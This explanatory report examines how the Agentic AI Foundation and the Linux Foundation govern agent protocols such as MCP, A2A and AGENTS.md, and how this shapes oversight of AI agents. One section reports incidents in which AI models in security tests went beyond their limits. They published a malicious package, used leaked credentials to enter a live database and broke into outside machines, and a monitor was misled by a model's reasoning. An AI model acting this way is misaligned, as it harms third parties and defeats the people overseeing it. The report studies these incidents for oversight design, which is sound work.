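# How Open-Source Foundations Shape De Facto Safety Standards for AI Agents

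## Background on agents, protocols and foundations

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions through software tools. For example, an agent might search a mailbox, write a reply, send it and book a meeting. A chatbot that only drafts the email is not an agent. An agent like this needs connections to mail servers, calendars, databases and often other agents. Companies used to write custom code for each connection, but since late 2024 they have moved towards a few shared protocols, which are public rules for the messages that two programs exchange.

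Open-source foundations now hold the best known of these protocols. A foundation here is a non-profit that holds an open-source project's trademarks, serves as its legal home and sets the rules for running it. The main one for agents is the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). The Linux Foundation, a US non-profit that hosts Linux, Kubernetes and many other projects, set it up in December 2025. Developers use AAIF's protocols because their customers and suppliers do, though no law requires them to. As a result, a protocol's requirements for human supervision of agents, and its omissions, tend to become ordinary practice before a legislature or formal standards body has considered the question.

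### One tool call, from request to result

Suppose a developer asks a coding program to remove the test accounts left over from last week. The coding program is the host application, which a person uses to run an agent. It controls what the agent may do and what the person sees. The program uses a language model, which produces text and cannot access a database by itself. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects the model to the database. The project's technical overview (Model Context Protocol, 2026) breaks the exchange down roughly as follows.

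1. The host application starts a small component, a client, for each server it connects to. A server here is a program that offers tools. It may run on the developer's own machine or somewhere on the internet.
2. The client asks the server for its tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the rules that covers this exchange, includes a sample tool, `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a database query.
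3. The host application merges the tools from all its servers into one list and gives the model access to it.
4. The model picks `execute_sql` and writes a query that deletes some accounts. The host application intercepts this choice before anything happens.
5. The client sends the server the tool's name and the query. The server runs the query and returns a result or an error.
6. The host application passes the result to the model, which answers the developer or asks for another tool.

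The last three steps can repeat hundreds of times before the developer sees an answer, and this loop makes the system an agent.

Step 4 is the natural place for a person to stop a bad deletion. MCP's maintainers, who can accept or reject changes to the project, make the host application responsible for that step. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host application enforces security policy and consent and handles decisions about what the user has authorised. The design deliberately gives each server only the information it needs and keeps the full conversation with the host application. This protects privacy, but it also means that the server holding the database cannot check whether the developer wanted to delete those accounts.

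In the version of MCP released on 28 July 2026, a server can respond to a call by requesting more input, such as a confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the user's reply attached. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, gave the example of checking with the user before running a query that would delete data. The request still goes through the host application, so the server can't get the user's confirmation this way unless that application has declared that it can put questions to users.

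These rules are all part of a specification, the text that defines how software must behave to follow a protocol. Specifications use capitalized words to show how binding each rule is. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason, and MAY marks a free choice. MCP requires every request to carry the protocol version (MUST), but only recommends that a human always be able to refuse tool calls (SHOULD). A host application that deletes the accounts without asking anyone therefore goes against a recommendation but still follows the protocol.

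Most developers copy or build on a protocol's reference implementation, the official code for its specification, instead of writing their own. MCP's reference implementation is a set of code kits in TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, which are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. The project updated them on the day it released the July version. The kits hide many of the protocol's details from developers, so a default setting in a kit may reach more products than a sentence in the specification does.

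### What MCP, A2A and AGENTS.md do

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created and released in November 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, is a protocol that agents use to find each other and exchange tasks. AGENTS.md, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a convention for a text file that gives coding agents instructions about a software project. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) hosts all three. MCP and AGENTS.md were among its founding contributions, according to its launch announcement (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025), and A2A followed on 17 August 2026.

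With A2A, an agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and hands the first agent a task. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) writes in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) that this happens "without a human brokering the handoff". The receiving agent does not have to reveal its plans, tools or prompts. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, point out that this lets companies cooperate without exposing their internals but makes debugging, verification and the assignment of liability harder. Seven of the paper's eight authors work at Microsoft, which is itself an AAIF member.

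Unlike the other two, AGENTS.md does not define messages between programs. It is a file where a project's owners write instructions for the model, such as which commands to run and which files to leave alone. The model reads the file along with the rest of its context, but nothing enforces the instructions unless the host application adds its own check.

### What a foundation holds, and for whom

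*Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) describes Google transferring the A2A protocol specification to a new, independent entity under the Linux Foundation. After such a donation, the new entity can own the project's name and web addresses and sign contracts. The foundation sets the licence terms under which people contribute and anyone may copy the work. It also holds a budget, typically for staff, events and legal help.

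An open-source licence lets anyone copy the code, change it and publish a rival version, but it does not let them use the project's trademarked name. A company that disliked a new safety rule in MCP could copy the specification and remove the rule, but the foundation could object if the company sold the result as MCP.

A project's maintainers, rather than its foundation, usually decide what goes into the specification, under rules that the project writes for itself. AAIF's website lists a governing board and a technical committee as separate bodies, and companies can buy only some of the seats. Somebody who wants a safety requirement in MCP therefore has to persuade engineers first. The board has more indirect influence, through money, the trademark and the choice of which projects to accept.

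US tax law distinguishes two kinds of non-profit that matter here. A charity under section 501(c)(3) must operate for purposes such as education, science or the relief of poverty, and must serve the public rather than private interests. Donors can deduct their gifts, and the law restricts how much the charity may lobby. The Apache Software Foundation and the Python Software Foundation are both charities. A trade association under section 501(c)(6) exists to promote the common business interests of its members. It may not pay out profits to them, but it can lobby far more freely than a charity can.

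The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) is a fund within the Linux Foundation, a 501(c)(6) trade association. Its top-tier members at launch were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its website gives its aim as advancing "the public interest in agentic AI innovation". That aim may well be sincere, and companies that sell agents have good commercial reasons to want agents that don't damage their customers' databases. But the legal form doesn't require the foundation to put the public interest first when it conflicts with members' commercial interests. Charitable status wouldn't guarantee good safety rules either, since a charity's maintainers can also come mostly from large companies.

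### Kinds of standard

MCP and A2A are de facto standards, which most of an industry follows because others do, without a law or formal standards body requiring it. A formal standard is one that a recognised body has adopted under its own voting rules. National standards bodies vote on standards at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and CEN and CENELEC fill the same role in Europe. ISO/IEC 42001, a formal standard from 2023, covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems.

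Most formal standards are voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. In practice, de facto standards can constrain developers more. A developer can ship a product without ever reading ISO/IEC 42001, but the product will not connect to other MCP software if it gets MCP's message format wrong.

Standards also differ in purpose. An interoperability standard lets products from different makers work together. Business demand for such standards is strong because common protocols, as Axios reported in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), give companies flexibility to choose AI providers on cost or performance. A security standard protects a system against attackers. For example, the July version of MCP requires clients to check which login service issued a response before they act on it, which blocks one way of tricking them. A safety standard limits the harm a system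 does, including when no attacker is involved and every password is valid.

In the deletion request, the messages may be well formed and the developer's login genuine, yet the agent may still delete paying customers' accounts along with the test accounts. Xiong and colleagues make the same point about MCP in general. A tool description can specify what the tool does and how to call it, but it doesn't guarantee that a given call is authorised or safe in context. MCP and A2A are primarily interoperability standards that increasingly cover security, but how much they cover safety is harder to determine.

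### Five oversight functions

People need five things to supervise an agent, and these can serve as a checklist for any specification. The examples continue to use the developer and the database.

- Identity: whose agent is this? The database owner can trace a deletion to a particular developer's agent, and not just to "coding assistant, version 1.0".
- Limits on authority: what may it do? The agent's credentials work on the test database, and the production database refuses them.
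- Approval: when must a person agree first? Queries that only read data run freely. A query that deletes anything waits until the developer has seen it and accepted it.
- Records: what can someone reconstruct afterwards? The log holds the query, the time, the result and the name of whoever approved it.
- Interruption: how does it stop? The developer presses a button that halts the agent and cancels its access, and the agent itself has a way to give up.

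An incident from 2026 shows what happens when most of these are missing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 was told to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

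The model decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Early on it reasoned that doing this on the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack, but it then convinced itself that the internet around it was simulated. It took more than a thousand further actions to get an account. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked its credentials, and the model used them to access the company's live database.

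The model had registered with a disposable email address, which would not have shown PyPI who was responsible. Anthropic said in its first report on the matter, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

The limits were also weak. The instructions never stated which systems were in scope, and the network, the one barrier that should have held, was open when it should have been closed. Anthropic later reran parts of the episode with a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. This result comes from one model in one strange situation, but it is a reason to distrust any limit that exists only as text for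 the model to read, including an AGENTS.md file, and to prefer limits that the surrounding software enforces.

No human took part between the model's actions, so no one was asked to approve them. Anthropic had full transcripts but began searching them for this kind of event only on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. Even a complete record can be misread. When Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors on the transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions because it was misled by the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. In July, Anthropic had also relied on the model's stated beliefs when it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew that interpretation in September.

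The session ended when it ran out of time, while the model was preparing another package. Another of the four incidents is more informative about interruption. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but the abort command failed, again because of a configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine.

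Anthropic attributes the incidents to the configuration errors and the models' own reasoning, and does not trace any of them to a protocol. It also tested a check from Claude Code, its coding agent. In automatic mode, Claude Code screens each action before it runs and turns to the user after three refusals in a row. Anthropic estimates that this check would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions, but only 7% of an internal research model's actions in another incident. The check is part of Anthropic's own host application, and MCP would connect the same tools to another company's host application that had no such check.

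## How a donated project becomes a standard

Anthropic wrote MCP, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft now build it into products that compete with Anthropic's. One company's protocol reaches its competitors' products in roughly six steps, each taken for a different reason.

1. A company releases the protocol openly, so that anyone can use it for free. The company earns its money elsewhere, and its main product becomes more useful with each tool that outsiders connect.
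2. Rivals adopt the protocol. Supporting one that already works costs them less than inventing an alternative and persuading toolmakers to use it.
3. The company donates the protocol to a foundation. It gives up formal control in the hope of wider use and outside help.
4. The neutral home reduces rivals' fear of dependence. A company that builds on somebody else's protocol takes a risk, because the owner might later change the licence or favour its own products. Economists call this a hold-up problem.
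5. Tools and skills accumulate. Developers learn the protocol, write connectors for it and answer each other's questions about it.
6. Leaving becomes costly, because a company that switches loses all of those connectors and has to retrain its staff.

The steps can overlap or happen in a different order. Rivals adopted MCP long before Anthropic donated it, and Google donated A2A before it had a stable specification.

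### How MCP spread before the donation

The economic case for a shared protocol rests mostly on the number of separate connections it avoids. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* gives the example of five AI applications that each need to reach ten systems, such as databases and ticket trackers. Without a common protocol, developers have to write and maintain fifty connections. If every application and system supports the same protocol, they need only fifteen implementations. Adding a sixth application would then take one more implementation instead of ten more connections.

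AI companies had already tried to solve this separately. Nick Cooper, an OpenAI engineer on MCP's steering committee, told GitHub that each platform had its own plug-in system and that none got much traction. A toolmaker who wrote for one company's system reached only that company's users. MCP offered toolmakers a way to avoid choosing between these systems. Anthropic published working example servers alongside the specification, so developers could try it immediately.

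David Soria Parra, an Anthropic engineer, proposed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers, in the summer of 2024, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). Anthropic released the protocol on 25 November 2024. Within weeks, engineers from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI were contributing. Early on, the protocol added support for OAuth, a common login standard, which let companies run MCP servers remotely instead of on each developer's machine. GitHub credits this change with making MCP practical for large companies.

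The most important adopter was OpenAI, which announced its support four months after MCP's release. On 26 March 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "people love MCP and we are excited to add support across our products". OpenAI had been Anthropic's most direct competitor, and after its decision a toolmaker could reach both companies' users with one server. The commentary *MCP vs A2A in 2026* (2026) compares the decision to Apple's 1998 iMac, which had only USB ports and so forced makers of printers and keyboards to support USB. OpenAI added MCP gradually, first to its kit for building agents in March, then to its main developer interface in May and to a developer mode in ChatGPT in September.

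MCP also adopted formal rules while it still belonged to Anthropic. In July 2025 the project introduced Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), documents that anyone can use to propose a change. The project said at the time that informal processes had worked for a small team but were reaching their limits. The new rules created three ranks. Maintainers look after particular components, core maintainers guide the specification, and lead maintainers make final decisions.

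By the time Anthropic donated MCP on 9 December 2025, developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers. According to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editor Cursor supported the protocol, and Amazon, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft offered cloud services for running MCP servers. Two weeks before the donation, a post on the Model Context Protocol blog had called MCP "the de-facto standard" for its purpose.

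### What the foundation added to MCP

Most of the growth in downloads came later, which seems to conflict with this account. The July 2026 figure comes from Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), and the others come from the donation announcement and the project's second-anniversary post.

| Date | Monthly downloads of MCP's code kits | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | near zero | Soria Parra and Delimarsky |
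| November 2025 | over 90 million | Soria Parra and Delimarsky |
| December 2025 (donation) | over 97 million | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | over 400 million | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | over 700 million | Soria Parra and Delimarsky |

The kits had passed 5 billion total downloads by November 2026, with more than 4.5 billion in the preceding year, so less than a tenth came before the donation. But nearly all the companies whose adoption made MCP a standard had decided to adopt it before the donation. Downloads are also a loose measure of use, because automated systems fetch the kits again whenever they build or test a product, and the counts don't all cover the same programming languages.

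The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January, and that calls more than doubled in August alone. The foundation attributes this growth to OpenAI expanding the tools available in ChatGPT and to the July version of MCP, which made it easier for server owners to handle heavy traffic. OpenAI controls the first cause, and MCP's maintainers delivered the second under rules that predate the donation. Agents also became much more capable during 2026, which would have increased tool use under any owner. The foundation's own contribution to the growth is unknown, because nobody can observe how MCP would have grown if it had stayed at Anthropic. It was probably small for the large AI companies, which had already committed to MCP.

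Anthropic's donation of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) changed little in the project's daily work. "For MCP little changes," the project wrote that day, and the same maintainers kept making decisions about the specification. Outsiders mainly gained assurance about the future. For example, Anthropic can no longer take back the protocol's name or sell it to another company.

AAIF's members said that this assurance mattered. In the Agentic AI Foundation launch announcement, Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services said that a neutral home lets developers "invest confidently" in MCP, and Dane Knecht of Cloudflare spoke of building agents without fear of lock-in. But both companies had supported MCP while Anthropic owned it, so their statements are weak evidence that its ownership had been holding them back. Neutral ownership may matter more to cautious latecomers such as banks, whose purchasing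 departments ask who controls a technology before they rely on it. Shawn Edwards, Bloomberg's chief technology officer, predicted in the same announcement that the foundation would widen adoption in finance. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reports that AAIF had 305 members by October 2026, including the Royal Bank of Canada. But a company can join without using MCP, so membership does not show adoption.

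### Why leaving is hard, and what that means for safety

More than 2,500 people have contributed to MCP, and its servers now reach well beyond office software. The 3D program Blender has an official MCP server, two professional tools for video and animation added built-in servers in September 2026, and hobbyists and engineers use MCP to direct robots. If a rival protocol appeared with much better rules on human approval, a host application that switched to it would lose access to these servers until their owners supported the new protocol too. The owners would have little reason to do so while most host applications still used MCP. Either side could support both protocols, but the weaker rules would then remain available.

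Government backing does not necessarily break such a deadlock. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* recounts the defeat of OSI, a set of networking standards whose model ISO published in 1983. The US government told its agencies in 1988 to buy OSI products and began enforcing this in 1990. TCP/IP, the protocols that now run the internet, won anyway because working code came free with many Unix computers. OSI's defeat shows that a formal standard with a purchasing mandate can lose to software that people already run. The commentary goes further and concludes from this and a few similar cases that the winner is usually whichever standard ships first and spreads fastest, and almost never the technically better one, but a handful of famous contests is too little evidence for so strong a rule.

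Anyone who wants better oversight of agents therefore has a strong reason to work on MCP itself rather than on a competitor. But MCP's success also makes it harder to change. A new absolute requirement would put some existing products in breach of the specification, and each additional product means more people who would object. Such a requirement would have been easiest to add in the winter of 2024–25, when hardly anyone outside Anthropic was paying attention to MCP.

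### A2A, which Google donated early

Google donated A2A sooner after its release than Anthropic donated MCP. Google announced the protocol with more than 50 partner companies on 9 April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation 75 days later, on 23 June, according to *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic had kept MCP for just over a year. Surapaneni and colleagues, who announced the transfer for Google, said it would keep A2A independent of any vendor and provide long-term stewardship and intellectual property management.

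Most of the specification's development came after that. Version 1.0, the first stable version, appeared on 12 March 2026, almost nine months after the Linux Foundation took ownership. It added signed agent cards, which let one agent check cryptographically who published another's description. The changes were extensive. Ghumare writes in *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* that nearly everything in the 2025 guides to A2A, including his own, is now wrong in its technical details. The project moved into AAIF in August, and by November version 1.1 was a release candidate.

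The number of organisations supporting A2A grew from about 50 at launch to about 100 at the donation. It had passed 150 by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), and the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) still gave "over 150" in August. Support can mean anything from a logo on a web page to a finished product. Microsoft and Amazon did build A2A into their cloud platforms. AAIF also describes a large consumer use, in which Celia, the built-in assistant on Huawei's phones, uses A2A to hand tasks to agents inside other apps. But Rijo counts only 5 of 22 AI firms as users. The sample is small, but the count suggests that "de facto standard" fits A2A less well than MCP.

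One reason may be that an MCP server is useful as soon as one host application can call it. An A2A agent needs other agents to work with, and fewer companies have those.

Neutral ownership may have mattered more to A2A than to MCP, since Google's rivals could join before they had invested much. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all adopted MCP in its first year, while Anthropic owned it. Their adoption is a counterexample to the Agentic AI Foundation's stronger claim that a group containing direct competitors "only holds together under governance that no single participant controls".

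### Why companies give software away

*Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) examines why companies and other organisations donated 43 AI projects to two Linux Foundation bodies between May 2018 and October 2022. It draws on the pitches donors made before donating, the blog posts they published afterwards, a questionnaire answered by maintainers of 16 projects, and interviews with ten maintainers and two foundation employees.

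All 16 respondents said that attracting new contributors was an important motive for their company. Other motives were more adoption (88%), the foundation's support services (87%), open governance (81%), the company's reputation (75%) and faster development (69%). Influencing industry standards ranked lower, at 63% (ten respondents). One maintainer described the donation as continuing the same work while expecting "a community helping us achieve our own goals".

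Interviewees emphasized standards more than questionnaire respondents did. The foundations' executive director said that donors all want their project to succeed in the long term and become the de facto choice for its function. Meta donated PyTorch, its software for building AI models, in 2022, and several interviewees thought Meta's aim was to defeat Google's competing TensorFlow. They worked on other projects, so this was speculation, and no PyTorch maintainer answered the questionnaire.

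Managers decided to donate the project in 44% of cases, but developers pushed for it themselves in 38%. Some of the developers' reasons were ordinary. Two maintainers at a large consultancy wanted to use Slack and Discord, which their employer made difficult. Another donated a project he called his "baby" so that it would survive his departure from the company.

With 16 respondents, one person's answer moves a percentage by about six points, and people may describe their employer's motives generously. Osborne also worked for the Linux Foundation as a research contractor, which the study discloses as a possible source of bias. Even so, the broad finding that companies expect something in return is hard to dispute, because the donors said so themselves. The study's list of motives does not include safety, and the closest item is better software quality. Most of these projects were tools for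 data scientists, so their donors had less reason to think about safety than the owner of an agent protocol does. Still, its absence from the list gives reason not to treat donation as evidence of concern for safety.

A donation also doesn't guarantee the help that donors hope for. Osborne cites Yue and Nagle (2024), who found that total activity did not rise after PyTorch moved to its foundation. Meta contributed significantly less, chip makers contributed more, and app developers and cloud companies contributed about the same. This fits the hold-up explanation fairly well. Chip makers depend on PyTorch working with their hardware, so Meta's control was riskiest for them, and they had the most to gain when it ended.

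### Kubernetes and the age of a donated project

The usual model for a foundation like AAIF is the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which the Linux Foundation set up in 2015 around Kubernetes, Google's software for running programs across many machines. Surtani (2026), AAIF's chief technology officer, argues in *Catch Them Early* that the two foundations began in very different conditions. In his account, Kubernetes drew on a decade of Google's experience with Borg, an internal system for the same job, and the whole industry was already adopting Kubernetes.

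Kubernetes reached version 1.0 only in July 2015, on the day Google announced the donation, and neither Docker nor Amazon offered it to customers until late 2017. Google donated a mature design before the market had chosen a standard, whereas Anthropic donated MCP when its design was still young but the market had largely chosen it. The difference matters for safety because years of internal use expose failures that engineers can design against before outsiders depend on the software. MCP's designers had about a year of public use to learn from, and much of that use was by developers watching their own coding tools.

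AAIF has also grown faster than CNCF did. CNCF admitted its second project in 2016 and its tenth in 2017. AAIF went from three projects to ten in under eleven months, with four joining on 22 October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Anthropic contributed Agent Skills, a format for packaging instructions and scripts that agents load when needed. OpenAI contributed Open Responses, a common way for applications to call different companies' models. Hugging Face contributed OpenEnv, for building the environments in which developers train agents, and Alibaba contributed OpenSandbox, which runs agents' code in isolation. OpenSandbox is directly relevant to limiting an agent's authority, and a shared way of isolating agents could improve safety more than many written rules.

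### AAIF's entry phases

AAIF originally had two phases for active projects, Growth and Impact. Growth required successful production use "at a wide scale", and Impact required nearly the same. MCP, A2A and goose, an agent program from the payments company Block, met this test easily. Surtani complains that a foundation with such a test admits only work "that has already won". He describes turning away, or being unable to place, projects such as a popular developer tool with a single maintainer.

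On 1 September 2026, Surtani announced that AAIF's board and technical committee had added a lower phase called Sandbox. According to Surtani, they also tightened the Growth phase by giving it specific conditions and reserving the phrase "wide-scale" for the Impact phase.

| Phase | What a project needs to enter |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | A working implementation, a named and active maintainer, and either early outside interest or a credible case that the project should exist |
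| Growth | Production use by two unaffiliated organisations, code contributions from at least two organisations over six months, and a written growth plan that a sponsor on the technical committee accepts |
| Impact | Wide-scale use |

A Sandbox project gets basic infrastructure and a neutral home, but no funding, marketing or code scanning. It has a checkpoint after six months and must apply for Growth within twelve. If it misses that deadline, the technical committee opens a discussion about archiving it. Surtani presents this timetable as the answer to the objection that a foundation with a low bar will simply collect projects. AAIF will publish how many projects it accepts, promotes and archives each year. Surtani says that having archived none after two years would show that the foundation is being too conservative.

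His main reason for entering early is that shared governance is easy to set up before a project has many users and hard to impose afterwards. His example is OpenTracing and OpenCensus, two overlapping projects for tracking requests through software, whose later merger was painful more because of governance than technology. He also admits that foundations have an interest in early entry, since they tend to keep the projects they catch early. He describes the two-organisation requirement and the twelve-month limit as judgement calls and invites people to challenge them.

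The argument about cost applies at least as well to oversight. If a protocol has only two production users, requiring software to record who approved each action would break almost nothing. But AAIF judges projects on adoption, community and commitment to the foundation, and none of the published thresholds covers whether a person can supervise or stop an agent that uses the project. A sponsor could raise this when reviewing a growth plan but is not required to.

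The change also makes AAIF's name a less reliable sign of a project's importance. Before September 2026, a new AAIF project was supposed to have wide production use, but now it may have only a working program, one maintainer and a good argument. A company choosing a protocol, or a regulator deciding which protocols to examine, needs to check each project's phase.

### From foundation project to ISO standard: SPDX

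A foundation's specification can also become a formal standard. SPDX is a format for listing the components of software and their licences. A Linux Foundation working group began it in 2010 and published version 1.0 in 2011. Companies used it to check that they were complying with open-source licences, and later to find which of their products contained a vulnerable component.

In 2021 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published SPDX version 2.2.1 as ISO/IEC 5962. They adopted an existing specification submitted by the Joint Development Foundation, a Linux Foundation affiliate that has the right to submit finished specifications to their joint committee for a vote by national bodies. This route is much quicker than normal ISO drafting, though the ISO/IEC standard came ten years after the first version of SPDX.

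GitHub names SPDX among the projects whose path MCP is following. But MCP changes much faster. It had five versions of its specification in under two years, and the July 2026 version changed its basic design. An ISO edition would fix one version while developers moved on to the next, as happened to SPDX when version 3.0 came out in 2024. ISO status would still help governments, which find it easier to cite a formal standard in a law or a purchasing contract. But the submission route starts from a finished text, so if MCP's maintainers had left out an oversight requirement, national bodies would have to propose it in comments, late in the process and with products already on the market.

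## Who decides: fees, seats and vetoes

Suppose a bank wants MCP to require a person's approval before an agent deletes data. MCP currently recommends only that a person be able to refuse a tool call. The bank could join AAIF, win over its board and chair one of its working groups. None of this would bring it closer to a new rule, because the board has no vote on MCP's text. Eight MCP maintainers vote on it, and two of them can veto any decision the others make.

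Who holds power in a foundation depends on who votes on each kind of decision, how many votes it takes, who picks the voters, and who can change these rules. These arrangements usually differ between the foundation and each of its projects.

### What AAIF's dues buy

Companies can join the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) in three paid tiers. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can join free as Associates. Paying members must also belong to the Linux Foundation. The prices below, from AAIF's membership page, are for organisations that already do. An organisation new to both pays $5,000 to $20,000 more.

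| Tier | Annual dues | Members | Total at list price | Board seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | 8 (the limit) | $2.8 million | 8, guaranteed |
| Gold | $200,000 | at least 29 | at least $5.8 million | 1, elected |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | at least 112 | at least $0.56 million | none listed |
| Associate | free | non-profits, universities, government bodies | $0 | none |

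The Gold and Silver counts are minimums because they leave out members who joined in May. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 18 new Gold and 79 new Silver members in February. It added Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo to the Gold tier in August (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) and announced another 7 Gold and 33 Silver members in October. Shopify was already a Gold member before February. The sums assume that no member has left or negotiated a discount.

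Even on these low counts, the eight Platinum members pay less than a third of the dues but hold eight of the nine board seats. Each Platinum seat costs $350,000, while the Gold members together pay at least $5.8 million for one seat, more than 16 times as much. A single Gold member pays 57% of the Platinum price for the right to nominate a candidate for the one seat it shares with at least 28 others.

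Besides paying dues, three Platinum members donated AAIF's first projects and pay engineers to work on them. Many Gold members may have little interest in a board seat and join for the events, the publicity or early news of AAIF's plans. But a Gold member that wants a seat of its own can't buy one, because the Platinum tier is full. The tier's eight companies are the same ones named in Campus Technology's *Newly Launched Agentic AI Foundation Brings Together Tech Giants* (2025).

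The tiers also differ in access to the people in charge. Platinum members can attend private advisory sessions with the Linux Foundation and with each other. Gold members get an annual strategy meeting with AAIF's leadership, and Silver members get 45 minutes of office hours each quarter.

In April 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page listed influence over the budget and "full voting rights on key governance and policy decisions" as benefits for Platinum companies. The current page lists neither, and instead lists "direct input" on strategy, new projects and policy. The guaranteed seats remain, so the new wording probably doesn't change who votes.

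### The board, and the charter behind it

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page listed eight people in July 2026. David Nalley of Amazon Web Services is the chair and April Kyle Nassi of Google is the treasurer. The others work for OpenAI, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Anthropic, Bloomberg and Shopify. Shopify's Zhong Wu represents the Gold members. Block is entitled to a seat but had no representative listed. Anthropic's representative is an intellectual property lawyer. OpenAI's is Nick Cooper, who also helps decide what goes into MCP.

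If the board decides by simple majority, five Platinum members can carry any vote, and with all nine seats filled, Wu's vote matters only when the Platinum members split four to four. The voting rule depends on AAIF's charter, and neither the membership page nor the board's page gives the thresholds. Under the terms on the membership page, every benefit is subject to that charter, and AAIF may change benefits at any time. Anyone planning a campaign that depends on a board vote should ask AAIF for the charter first.

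AAIF is a directed fund, the Linux Foundation's term for a budget that supports a particular group of projects and has its own board. The charters of similar funds suggest what to look for in AAIF's. LF Edge (2021), another directed fund, admits only representatives, invited guests and a few others to its board meetings, and keeps the meetings private unless the board decides otherwise. The Linux Foundation's *Directed Fund Participation Agreement* for the Confidential Computing Consortium lets that fund's board amend its own charter with the Linux Foundation's approval. If AAIF's charter has the same clause, the eight companies with guaranteed seats could rewrite the rule that guarantees those seats, subject to the same approval.

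### The Technical Committee admits projects

AAIF's board appointed a Technical Committee in early 2026 with one representative from each Platinum member. According to Nalley (2026) in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, the committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. It meets every two weeks, and anyone may watch the meetings live or recorded.

In July, the Agentic AI Foundation still listed committee members from the same eight companies, with Anthropic's member as chair and Microsoft's as co-chair. Block's member is the creator of goose.

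A project needs votes from more than half of all committee members, which means five of the eight, and then the board's approval. Four companies can therefore keep a project out, and an absence has the same effect as a vote against. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's instructions for applicants, a project's owner doesn't have to be an AAIF member and gets written reasons if the project is refused. The owner can apply again after three months if the project has made progress.

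The instructions don't call for a company to abstain when its own project comes up. OpenAI, for example, has a seat on both bodies that must approve a new project. The design of its Open Responses, which AAIF admitted in October, draws on OpenAI's existing interface for developers, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026). One vote in eight isn't enough to admit a project, but at least six of AAIF's ten projects came from Platinum members, so each of these companies has a reason to favor the others' proposals.

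The committee's power is limited to admitting and reviewing projects. It can refuse to host a protocol that gives people no way to stop an agent, but it can't add to the specification of a project that AAIF already hosts.

### Working groups are open to more members

AAIF's board also set up seven working groups, which write proposals for the board and the Technical Committee. In February, Nalley wrote both that a Platinum member chaired each group and that the chairs came from the Platinum and Gold tiers. By May neither description fitted well. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* page listed no chairs from Platinum companies, and OpenAI and Google supplied two of the seven co-chairs. People from Cisco and IBM chaired two groups each, and people from Shopify, Diagrid and the start-up Runlayer chaired one each.

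AAIF has since written this wider access into its membership terms. Both Gold and Silver members may chair a group, and Associates may propose new groups, subject to approval. Pineda explained the change in a June post on AAIF's blog, *A Stronger Voice* (2026). He wrote that AAIF wants members "holding the pen", and that members had told him they wanted to contribute but found the way in "foggy".

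Several groups work on the oversight functions. Identity & Trust covers whose agent is acting and how permissions pass between agents, and Nalley also gave it the task of keeping a human in the loop. Observability & Traceability covers records, in the form of audit and forensics. Agentic Commerce covers payment authorisation, a special case of approval. No group's description includes interrupting an agent. Accuracy & Reliability comes closest, with failure management and recovery, but that doesn't cover stopping an agent that is successfully carrying out the wrong task.

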